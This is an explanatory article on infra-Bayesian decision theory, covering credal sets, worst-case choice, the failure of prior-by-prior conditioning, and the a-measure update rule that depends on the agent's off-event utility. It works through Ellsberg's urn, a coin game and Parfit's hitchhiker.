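# Infra-Bayesian belief updating that depends on the agent's utility function

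## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what is a belief update for?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe in full. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent holds. It ranks its plans by how well each one does under the distribution in the set that is worst for that plan. The theory grew out of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

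An infra-Bayesian agent needs a utility function to update its beliefs on evidence, because the update rule uses the utility the agent would have got if the evidence had come out differently. A utility function assigns each complete course of events a number between 0 and 1 according to how good it is. This dependence on utility is counterintuitive. A wet street is evidence of rain, and it seems that it should be equally good evidence for a farmer who hoped for rain and a neighbor who had planned a picnic.

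Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented the framework on the forum LessWrong in August 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes five months of joint work in which Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, dates the introduction to 26 August and the first technical posts to 27 August. Statisticians, economists and philosophers had long studied sets of probabilities under the name of imprecise probability. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy described the framework's main novelty as its link to reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn by acting and observing the results.

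Diffractor and Vanessa have since added a note to their post recommending that newcomers read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, because the post's notation is obsolete and they did not optimize it for teaching. Brittany Gelb published that series in five parts between May and December 2025. She first gives the motivation, then reviews ordinary reinforcement learning. Parts three and four rebuild that theory with sets of distributions in place of single ones. Part five goes beyond plain sets to treat Newcomb's problem and related puzzles, in which a predictor rewards or punishes an agent for what it predicts the agent will do. The outline of the five parts does not list the update rule, so the 2020 posts still matter for that topic.

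### Beliefs and goals in the Bayesian picture

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each possibility that it considers. When it learns that some event E has happened, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating on evidence E in two steps. The agent sets the probability of everything incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Suppose an agent gives three explanations the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the evidence rules out the last. The other two become 0.625 and 0.375, still in the ratio of five to three.

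The agent uses its utility function only after updating, when it chooses an action. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Two agents with the same prior and opposite utility functions will therefore hold the same beliefs after seeing the same evidence, but use them to pursue opposite goals.

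### An agent smaller than its world

Kosoy and Appel set out to fix a problem with the prior. No learner can treat every conceivable environment as equally likely, so it has to start with a restricted class of hypotheses. The setting is called realizable if the true environment is in that class and the prior gives it a probability above zero. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions will come to match what happens, as long as the agent keeps following the same policy. If the true environment is not in the class, the setting is non-realizable and the guarantee no longer holds.

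How bad that is varies, as the coin examples in Gelb's first part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, show. Suppose an agent assumes a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. Its probability for heads on the next flip is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the flips alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half. The agent misses the pattern, but no hypothesis in its class would have served it better. Now suppose the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven flips and gives heads a probability of 6/9, but the next eight flips are tails. It then gives tails a probability of 11/17, but the next sixteen flips are heads. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome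 that won't appear at all in the next run, and its predictions never improve.

Adding doubling runs to the hypothesis class would solve the problem for coins. This doesn't work for an agent in the physical world, because the agent is part of what it has to model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles such agents face, includes the need to use models that fit inside the environment they describe. Kosoy gave Filan two versions of the argument. The first is that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computing power than the agent itself, but a world that contains the agent takes more. The second is a paradox of self-reference. If you can read a prediction of what you will do next and then do the opposite, the prediction can't be reliable.

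A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that size settles the matter. Suppose a learner has to find out which of two functions is labeling graphs with numbers. One gives the size of the largest clique (a group of points that are all linked to one another), and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general, but the learner can ask for the label of a graph in which every pair of points is linked. If the label equals the number of points, it comes from the first function, and if it is 1, it comes from the second. So a learner can identify the right hypothesis even when computing it is infeasible in general. A reply in the same thread agreed but thought this mostly immaterial, since it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact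 description of the real universe. That seems right, but it only shows that the true hypothesis is missing from the class, which can be harmless, as in the alternating coin example.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An agent that cannot describe the whole world may still be able to describe part of it. Diffractor and Vanessa use the example of an endless sequence of bits with the property "every other bit is a 0". The matching hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which, say, the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0. Under some of these distributions the odd-numbered bits behave like fair coin flips, under others they are all 1, and under others they follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

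A set of probability distributions is a credal set if it is closed (it contains its limit points) and convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its members). For a single yes-or-no question, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't average over the set and go back to a single distribution. Kosoy answered that any average makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. For instance, an average that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips assigns probability 1 to half of them being 1s in the long run. More generally, an agent can only use averages that it can compute, which commits it to what Kosoy called "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The credal set avoids this commitment because the agent assigns no probabilities to the set's members. This kind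 of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

Without probabilities over the members of the set, the agent has no single expected utility to maximize. Infra-Bayesian agents instead use the worst-case rule, or maximin, which selects the plan whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Daniel Ellsberg's urn example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), illustrates the rule. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and a winning bet is worth a utility of 1.

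| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Probability of winning, over the set | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The worst-case rule favors I over II and IV over III. Many people in experiments choose the same way. No single probability distribution can account for both choices, because preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than blue, and preferring IV to III requires blue to be more probable than red.

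Most agents have to choose more than once. A history is the record of actions and observations up to some moment, and a policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. The worst-case rule applies to whole policies. Kosoy and Appel use the name Murphy for whatever picks the worst environment. We can imagine Murphy as an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses the environment, though the theory doesn't require such an opponent to exist. If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, and usually higher.

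The agent can also hold several credal sets as rival hypotheses and give them an ordinary prior, so it need not plan around every disaster it can think of. It assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages the results using the prior. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.8 and a policy guarantees 0.6 under it, while the other has a weight of 0.2 and the policy guarantees only 0.1. The policy then scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

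Gelb uses a betting game to show what the agent gains. There are two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of them, and the player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob is a Bayesian. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks, he gives one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so some bet always looks profitable to him. But Omega foresees his answers to both questions and asks one he will get wrong whenever it can. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or about 48 cents a round. Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way in which Omega might pick. In the worst case, either bet has a negative expected payoff and refusing has a payoff of zero, so she refuses. Gelb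 notes that Bob could also avoid these losses, but only by supposing that his bet somehow influences the true answer.

### Two jobs for an update

An agent can update its beliefs to make them more accurate or to act well. Philosophers have defended Bayes' rule on both grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguments that an agent who updates in some other way will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money, and others that appeal only to the accuracy of the agent's beliefs. Since both kinds of argument lead to the same rule, a Bayesian never has to decide which purpose matters more.

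Kosoy and Appel started from how an agent should act. They first required updates to be dynamically consistent, which means that the choice that looks best after the evidence arrives is the one the original plan prescribed. For example, a hiker who planned to turn back if it snowed still prefers to turn back when it snows.

Consequentialism is a different requirement. In the literature on updating, unlike in ethics, the word means that an agent choosing after seeing the evidence ignores what would have happened if the evidence had been different. For example, a driver who finds the bridge closed picks a detour without considering how pleasant the road across the bridge would have been.

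Prior-by-prior conditioning is the obvious way to update a credal set, and the standard one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The agent drops any distribution that gave the evidence a probability of zero and applies Bayes' rule to each of the others separately, without using its utility function. If it learns that the marble from Ellsberg's urn is not red, its range of probabilities for blue widens from [0, 2/3] to [0, 1].

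A Bayesian agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and consequentialism because expected utility is additive. A policy's expected utility is the sum of a contribution from the cases where the evidence appears and a contribution from the cases where it does not. If two policies differ only in what they do after the evidence appears, the second contribution is the same for both, so the agent can ignore it when comparing them. Worst-case expected utility does not split this way, because which distribution is worst for a policy depends on both contributions.

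The urn shows the effect. Suppose the agent will learn whether the marble is yellow and, if it is not, must bet on red or blue. If a yellow marble would have paid nothing, the two possible plans are bets I and II, and the agent picks red under the worst-case rule. If a yellow marble would have paid 1, the plans are bets III and IV, and the agent picks blue. In both cases the agent starts from the same credal set, learns that the marble is not yellow, and faces the same payoffs for red and blue. The only difference is the utility it would have got from a yellow marble. To stick to its plan, an agent must keep track of that utility. An infra-Bayesian agent does this with a constant attached to each distribution in its set, whereas prior-by-prior conditioning discards the information.

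## What goes wrong if every distribution in the set is conditioned separately?

Kosoy and Appel rejected conditioning each distribution separately because it can lead an agent to abandon its own plan. They showed this with a game simple enough to work through in full.

### A coin and two environments

Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent. The agent says "heads" or "tails" and gets a reward between 0 and 1, which is also its utility. The reward depends on which of two environments the agent is in:

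- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if it names the side that the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, saying "tails" gets 1 and saying "heads" gets 0.

The agent knows the coin is fair but has Knightian uncertainty about the environment, so it averages over the two sides of the coin and takes the worst case over the two environments. Its credal set also contains every mixture of COPY and REVERSE HEADS. These mixtures don't change the worst case, because a policy never does worse in a mixture than in the less favorable of the two environments.

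A deterministic policy fixes one answer for each side of the coin, so there are four of them.

| Answer if the coin shows heads | Answer if it shows tails | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

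For example, an agent that always matches the coin gets 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails in REVERSE HEADS, for an average of 0.25. The best policy under the worst-case rule is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.5.

Now the coin shows heads. An agent that uses prior-by-prior conditioning applies Bayes' rule within each environment. The coin was fair in both, so heads rules out neither, and in each of them the agent is now certain of heads. If it says "heads", it gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS. If it says "tails", it gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Before the toss, it preferred "tails". Given that it would say "tails" on tails, planning to say "tails" on heads as well was worth 0.5, while planning to say "heads" on heads was worth only 0.25. If it now breaks the tie in favor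 of "heads", it matches the coin, and its guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

A Bayesian agent would not have this problem. If it gives each environment a probability of one half, it is also indifferent once it sees heads, because either answer has an expected utility of 0.5. But it was already indifferent beforehand, because always saying "tails" and matching the coin both have an expected utility of 0.625.

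### Putting the other branch back

Diffractor and Vanessa repair the calculation by keeping the expected utility from the branch that didn't happen. If the coin had shown tails, the agent would have said "tails" and earned 1 in COPY or 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Tails had a probability of one half, so this branch contributes 0.5 to the agent's expected utility in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The rewards on heads are also halved, because heads had the same probability.

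| Answer, now that the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now prefers "tails", as it did when it made its plan. The two rankings must agree because the totals are the same as in the first two rows of the earlier table.

If the agent would instead have said "heads" on tails, the tails branch contributes 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is then 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the advice reverses. These comparisons cover only deterministic policies. Diffractor and Vanessa consider no other kind, partly because they don't want to assume that the agent has a source of randomness hidden from its environment.

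### Murphy chooses again

The conflict arises because conditioning each prior separately lets Murphy, the imagined opponent who picks the worst environment, choose a second time. When the agent made its plan, Murphy had to choose one environment for both sides of the coin. If the agent always says "tails", the worst environment on heads is COPY, where the agent gets 0. But COPY also gives the agent the full reward on tails, so Murphy can't have the bad result without the good one. After separate conditioning, the good result no longer counts, so Murphy can choose COPY if the agent is about to say "tails" and REVERSE HEADS if it is about to say "heads".

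We can check this diagnosis by letting Murphy choose separately for each side of the coin from the start. Against "always tails", Murphy would choose COPY on heads, for a reward of 0, and REVERSE HEADS on tails, for a reward of 0.5, so the policy would be worth 0.25. Matching the coin would also be worth 0.25, with Murphy choosing REVERSE HEADS both times. The agent's indifference after conditioning would therefore be correct if the credal set contained an environment that behaves like COPY on heads and like REVERSE HEADS on tails, but it contains none. The agent initially knows that the same environment governs both branches, and it loses this knowledge when it conditions each distribution separately.

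In Filan's interview, Kosoy explained the effect in terms of hedging. The best plan under the worst-case rule often avoids doing too badly in any branch, and an agent that discards every branch except the one it observes no longer has a reason to hedge. In the coin game, saying "tails" on heads is a hedge against REVERSE HEADS. The hedge is acceptable because the tails branch already provides 0.5 if the environment is COPY.

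Grünwald and Halpern (2014) argue in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that no single way of updating a credal set is right in general, and show the same conflict in a prediction problem. An agent has to predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, and a correct prediction is worth 1. It knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, it sees another quantity X, also 0 or 1, but it knows nothing about how X is related to Y. Its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y in which Y = 1 has probability 2/3. The best plan is to ignore X and always predict 1, which is right with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set.

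If the agent sees that X is 0 and conditions each distribution separately, some of the distributions say that Y is certainly 1 and others that it is certainly not. The agent's probability for Y = 1, which was exactly 2/3, is now anywhere from 0 to 1. The same happens if it sees that X is 1. In either case, the worst-case rule makes it choose its prediction at random with equal chances, which is right only half the time. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the agent knows in advance that it will abandon its plan whatever it sees.

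Here too, Murphy makes a separate choice for each observation. Under one distribution in the set, Y is certain to be 0 when X is 0, and under another, Y is certain to be 0 when X is 1. No distribution in the set has both properties, because Y would then never be 1. Grünwald and Halpern describe the two calculations as games in which an opponent chooses the distribution either before or after the observation.

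Their agent can randomize, so the conflict doesn't require deterministic policies. It also remains in the coin game when the agent has a private source of randomness. That agent should plan to say "tails" on tails, and on heads to say "heads" with probability one quarter, which guarantees an expected utility of 0.625. If it conditions prior by prior after seeing heads, it will instead say "heads" with probability one half, and the resulting policy guarantees only 0.5.

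### When the distributions disagree about the evidence

In the coin game, both environments give heads the same probability. When the probabilities differ, prior-by-prior conditioning also loses track of how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with two distributions that give an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. After conditioning, nothing in the new set shows that one distribution gave the observation fifty times the probability that the other did.

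Under the worst-case rule, it isn't enough to multiply each distribution's utilities by the probability it gave the evidence, as a Bayesian does when weighing hypotheses. Suppose a red light comes on with probability 0.5 in environment A and 0.01 in environment B. When it does, the agent must press one of two buttons. The left button is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while the right button is worth 0.1 in A and 1 in B. If the light stays off, the agent gets 0.5 in either environment.

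| Method | Left button: A, B | Right button: A, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition separately | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 | right |
| Multiply by the probability of the light | 0.5, 0 | 0.05, 0.01 | right |
| Also add the utility from the light staying off | 0.75, 0.495 | 0.30, 0.505 | left |

The agent plans in advance to press the left button, which has a worst case of 0.495, against 0.30 for the right. This fits the evidence, since the light is much more likely in A, where the left button is better. If the agent only multiplies, every utility in B becomes tiny, and it presses the right button instead. B then supplies the worst case for both buttons, even though the light is strong evidence against B. A Bayesian adds the scaled utilities together, so small numbers carry little weight, but the worst-case rule uses only the smallest. B stops being the worst case for the right button only when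 the agent adds back the 0.495 that it expected in B from the light staying off.

### Why side with the plan?

All of this assumes that the agent should agree with its earlier plan. A commenter on Diffractor and Vanessa's post asked why the earlier self, who cares what the agent says on heads, should be right and the later self, who is indifferent, should be wrong. The commenter made the question harder by changing the payoff for saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS from 0 to 0.1. The best plan is still to say "tails" every time, because matching the coin now guarantees only 0.3. But once the coin shows heads, saying "heads" guarantees at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might get nothing. An agent that conditions each prior separately now strictly prefers "heads", which seems reasonable.

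One respondent replied that the same question applies to Bayes' rule, since nothing compels an agent to respect the probabilities it held yesterday. They defended dynamic consistency as what the earlier self would want if it could bind the later one. They also pointed out that performance guarantees for learning algorithms are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm that departs from its original plan may fail to meet them. They allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that has since done more computation and whose earlier self had reason to trust the later reasoning more than its own.

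The case for the plan is easiest to see with many agents. Suppose a thousand agents each play the commenter's version once, all in the same environment, with separate coin tosses and no way to communicate. If they all follow the plan, they will average about 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. If they all condition separately, they will match the coin and average 1 in COPY but only about 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS. Anyone who wants the best guaranteed average would tell them to follow the plan. The argument is weaker for a single agent that plays once and has already seen heads, because it will never receive the utility from the tails branch. The argument works only if the agent still cares about the guarantee it had before the toss, which is what the commenter questioned.

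An agent that does care could also avoid the problem by never updating. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with an ordinary credal set can choose its whole policy at the start and follow it. But it would have to work out what to do after every possible history before seeing anything. An update rule lets the agent leave a decision until it comes up. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a software agent that uses such a rule. After each observation, it adds the expected utility of the ruled-out branches to its constants.

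## How does the infra-Bayesian update work, and where does the utility function enter?

Kosoy and Appel make the utility from ruled-out branches part of the belief. After an update, an infra-Bayesian agent generally holds a set of pairs, each a measure and a constant, instead of a credal set.

### Measures with a constant attached

A measure gives each outcome a weight of zero or more. A probability distribution is a measure whose weights sum to 1. An a-measure, short for affine measure, is a pair (m, b) in which m is a measure with any total weight and b is a constant of at least zero. If a function f assigns a utility to each outcome, its value under the a-measure is

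m(f) + b

Here m(f) is the utility of each outcome times its weight, summed over all outcomes. The constant b is utility that has already been counted, and the agent gets it whatever f is.

In the red light example, each environment becomes such a pair once the light is on. The measure's total weight is the probability of the light being on in that environment, and the constant is what the case where the light stays off contributes to expected utility. Environment A has a weight of 0.5 and a constant of 0.25, and environment B has a weight of 0.01 and a constant of 0.495.

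A set of a-measures gives f its worst-case expectation:

h(f) = inf (m(f) + b), over all pairs (m, b) in the set

The infimum (inf) is the lowest value in the set, or the limit the values approach if there is no lowest one. A credal set is the special case in which every measure has total weight 1 and every constant is 0.

Different sets can have the same h. For example, adding a pair whose value is never below that of some pair already in the set doesn't change any worst case. Kosoy and Appel therefore use the largest set with a given h, which includes every such pair. Some of these pairs, called sa-measures (signed a-measures), have negative weights and constants large enough to offset them. These pairs never determine a worst case on their own, so calculations can leave them out.

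An infradistribution is a closed, convex set that is complete in this sense, normalized, and meets some further technical conditions. Normalized means that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, so a utility of 0 in every outcome has the value 0, and a utility of 1 in every outcome has the value 1.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the set and the function h determine each other, so either can serve as the definition. Defined by h, an infradistribution differs little from a probability distribution. Under a probability distribution, a half-and-half mixture of two bets is worth exactly the average of their separate values, while under an infradistribution it is worth at least that average. This property is called concavity, and here it expresses the value of hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue has a worst-case expected value of 0, and so does a bet on yellow. Half of each pays 0.5 on any marble that isn't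 red, and two thirds of the marbles aren't red, so the mixture guarantees an expected value of 1/3.

### The two steps of an update

To update on an event E, the agent needs its off-event utility g, which says how much utility it would have got in each outcome that E rules out. The first step, the raw update, changes every pair in the set:

(m, b) → (m restricted to E, b + m(g outside E))

The agent multiplies the weight that m gave to each outcome outside E by that outcome's utility in g, adds the total to the constant, and then removes that weight from m. In the version that Aryal and colleagues implement, g assigns a return to an entire history, whereas the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning usually belongs to a single step.

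In the raw update, the agent evaluates a function f defined only on E by extending it to all outcomes, using g outside E, and then taking the worst-case expectation under its original beliefs. The notation h(f; g) denotes this expectation.

The evidence can also be uncertain. For example, someone who glimpses a marble in bad light might be more likely to report "not yellow" for some colors than for others. If L is the probability that an outcome would have produced the evidence, the agent evaluates L × f + (1 − L) × g. When L is always 0 or 1, this reduces to f on E and g off E.

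The second step is normalization. The agent subtracts h(0; g), the value it would have if everything in E were worth 0, and then rescales so that getting 1 everywhere in E has the value 1. The complete update is

(h | g)(f) = [h(f; g) − h(0; g)] / [h(1; g) − h(0; g)]

In the red light example, h(0; g) is the smaller constant, 0.25. The value of h(1; g) is the smaller of 0.5 + 0.25 and 0.01 + 0.495, which is 0.505. The denominator is therefore 0.505 − 0.25 = 0.255. After the raw update, the left button's worst case was 0.495 and the right button's was 0.30. Normalization changes these to 0.245/0.255, or about 0.96, and 0.05/0.255, or about 0.20. Normalization never changes which option is best, because it subtracts the same number from every option's worst case and divides by the same number.

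Normalization fails if h(1; g) equals h(0; g), because it would require dividing by zero. The two are equal when the worst-case value is the same whether everything in E is worth 1 or 0. This corresponds to conditioning on an event of probability zero in Bayesian theory, but it can happen even if most members of the set give the event a high probability. It only takes one member that gives the event probability zero and has a constant low enough to make it the worst case.

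### Why g cancels for a single distribution

Suppose that h comes from a single probability distribution P. Then the expectation splits into a part from E and a part from outside it:

h(f; g) = P(E) × (expected f, given E) + k

Here k is the contribution of g from outside E. It is the same for every f. Setting f to 0 gives h(0; g) = k, and setting f to 1 gives h(1; g) = P(E) + k. The update becomes

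[P(E) × (expected f, given E) + k − k] / [P(E) + k − k] = expected f, given E

This is Bayes' rule, and g has dropped out. A Bayesian can use any off-event utility at all and will get the same posterior.

With several distributions, each has its own constant k. For each option, the agent adds each distribution's k to its contribution from E and keeps the lowest total. It then subtracts the lowest k, which may come from a different distribution than the lowest total. In the red light example, B gives the worst case for the left button, while A gives the constant that the agent subtracts. The constants would cancel if they were all equal, but when they differ, they affect which distribution is the worst case for each option.

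Always setting g to 0 to avoid the problem would make the update ignore what would have happened outside E. Ignoring this made the agent abandon its plan in the red light example. Kosoy and Appel do grant that setting g to 0 gives the closest analogies to ordinary probability theory.

### Ellsberg's urn with a payoff for yellow

Ellsberg's urn is small enough to work out the update directly from the definition for every off-event utility. A marble is red with probability 1/3, blue with probability q and yellow with probability 2/3 − q, where q can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The agent learns that the marble is not yellow. If it had been yellow, the agent would have got utility c, a number between 0 and 1.

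Let f(red) and f(blue) be the payoffs that remain open. Before normalization, their value is the minimum over q of

f(red)/3 + q × f(blue) + (2/3 − q) × c

Changing q moves probability between blue and yellow, so in the worst case the whole 2/3 goes to whichever pays less. The minimum is f(red)/3 + (2/3) × min(c, f(blue)). If both open payoffs are 0, this equals 0, and if both are 1, it equals (1 + 2c)/3. The value after the update is therefore

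[f(red) + 2 × min(c, f(blue))] / (1 + 2c)

A bet on red pays 1 on red and 0 on blue, so it is worth 1/(1 + 2c). A bet on blue is worth 2c/(1 + 2c).

| Payoff c if yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | red |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | red |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 3/5 | blue |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | blue |

The preferred bet changes at c = 1/2, although the evidence and the two bets are the same in every row. By contrast, an agent that uses prior-by-prior conditioning gives blue a probability between 0 and 2/3 whatever c is. Its worst case is 1/3 if it bets on red and 0 if it bets on blue, so it always bets on red.

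The change happens because blue and yellow hedge each other. If yellow pays nothing, a bet on blue is risky because the urn may hold no blue marbles, while a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 regardless. If yellow pays well, the agent is covered when the urn holds no blue marbles, and betting on blue covers it when the urn holds no yellow ones.

An agent that can divide its stake can hedge exactly. Suppose it puts a share t on blue and the rest on red, so that it gets t if the marble is blue and 1 − t if it is red. The value rises with t until t = c, then falls, because beyond c the agent gives up payoff on red and gains nothing in the worst case. The best share on blue is therefore c. Blue then pays as much as yellow would have paid, so the agent's expected utility no longer depends on q. Viewed from before the draw, this plan guarantees an expected utility of (1 + c)/3. An agent that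 conditions prior by prior would split its stake evenly whatever c is, which is optimal only when c = 1/2. With c = 0, for instance, an even split guarantees 1/6, while putting everything on red guarantees 1/3.

### What kind of belief is left?

The values of the two bets in each row of the table add up to 1, but they are not the agent's new probabilities for red and blue. When c = 3/4, for example, a bet that pays 1 on blue is worth 3/5. A bet that pays only 3/4 on blue is also worth 3/5, because the formula caps the payoff on blue at c. If the agent's probability for blue were 3/5, the second bet would be worth 9/20.

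The agent's new belief is a set of a-measures. Its extreme members come from the urn with no blue marbles and the urn with no yellow ones:

| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blue marbles (q = 0) | 1/(1 + 2c) | 0 | 2c/(1 + 2c) |
| No yellow marbles (q = 2/3) | 1/(1 + 2c) | 2/(1 + 2c) | 0 |

Every other urn gives a mixture of these two, so the agent only has to calculate two totals and take the smaller. Aryal and colleagues use the same fact in their software. The raw update is linear, so it turns mixtures into mixtures and creates no new extreme points. Their agent therefore stores and updates only the extreme members that can determine a worst case.

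At both ends of c's range, the belief is an ordinary probability distribution. If c = 0, the formula becomes f(red), so the agent acts as though it were certain of red. If c = 1, the formula becomes [f(red) + 2 × f(blue)]/3, which corresponds to probabilities of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue. These are the two most extreme distributions that prior-by-prior conditioning produces. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already studied both cases as general rules.

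The first extreme relies on the urn with no blue marbles, which gave the evidence a probability of 1/3, the lowest of any urn in the set. The second relies on the urn with no yellow marbles, which made the evidence certain. When the ruled-out outcomes are worth 0, a distribution that gave the evidence a low probability tends to be the worst case, as environment B was when the agent only multiplied. When they are worth 1, such a distribution gets a large constant and is rarely the worst case.

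Between these ends, the new belief isn't a probability distribution or a credal set. Any credal set values a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 at exactly 0.5, since every distribution in the set agrees on it. With c = 1/2, the updated agent values a payoff of 0.5 on both red and blue at (0.5 + 2 × 0.5)/2 = 0.75. This value measures where the payoff lies between the worst and the best that E could still offer from the standpoint of the original plan. Kosoy has noted that updating a credal set usually produces an infradistribution that isn't a credal set. The agent in the urn example began with a plain set of distributions, and its utility function became part of its belief when it updated on the first piece of evidence.

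Gelb's more recent *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the fifth part of her series, uses simpler objects called contributions, which are measures whose total weight is at most 1. She works with losses and takes the highest expected loss over a set of contributions. Missing weight adds no loss, so it counts as an outcome with utility 1. A contribution is therefore equivalent to an a-measure whose total weight and constant add up to 1. Sets of contributions can represent the result of an update if the ruled-out outcomes were worth 1, because the agent can delete their weight. They can't represent the urn belief when c is between 0 and 1, because the a-measure for the urn with no yellow marbles has a total weight of 3/(1 + 2c), which is more than 1. The general update needs the constants as a separate part of the belief.

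### Updating when the agent has a policy

So far c has been a fixed payoff, but it can also depend on what the agent would have done, as the reward on tails did in the coin game. Suppose a yellow marble would have let the agent press one of two buttons, worth 0.4 and 0.6. If it would have pressed the first, c = 0.4 and it should now bet on red. If it would have pressed the second, c = 0.6 and it should bet on blue. The agent's utility function is the same in both cases, so it does not determine the update alone.

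Kosoy and Appel therefore define a second version of the rule for agents with policies. The agent's beliefs take the form of a belief function, which assigns a set of a-measures over histories to each policy. To update on an observed history, the agent has to supply its off-event utility g and its off-history policy, meaning everything it would do if that history did not occur. It then evaluates each possible continuation as follows:

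1. It joins the continuation to the off-history policy, which gives a complete policy, and looks up the set of a-measures for that policy.
2. It restricts each measure to histories that begin with the observed one, and adds the expected utility of the other histories to the constant.
3. It subtracts the same number and divides by the same number for all continuations, chosen so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1.

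The third step has to use common numbers because a policy can influence how likely the observed history was. For example, in the puzzle known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveler stranded in the desert and offers a lift to the city only if she predicts that the traveler will pay her on arrival. Suppose a traveler whose policy is to pay reaches the city with probability 0.99, and one whose policy is not to pay reaches it with probability 0.01. The traveler's utility is 0 for dying in the desert, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0.5 for surviving without paying.

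The traveler is now in the city and updates on having survived. The outcomes ruled out were worth 0, so they add nothing to the constants. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and not paying is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Dividing both by the common divisor, 0.99, gives 0.4 and about 0.005, so the traveler pays. If the traveler normalized each policy's set separately, it would divide 0.396 by 0.99 and 0.005 by 0.01, get 0.4 and 0.5, and refuse to pay, contrary to the best plan.

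Supplying a complete off-history policy is demanding, because an agent might have to know what it would have done in every situation it never encountered. Kosoy and Appel treat this requirement as part of a theoretical gold standard and acknowledge that real agents don't meet it.

### Updating more than once

If the agent uses the same g throughout, updating on two events one after the other, in either order, gives the same belief as a single update on both.

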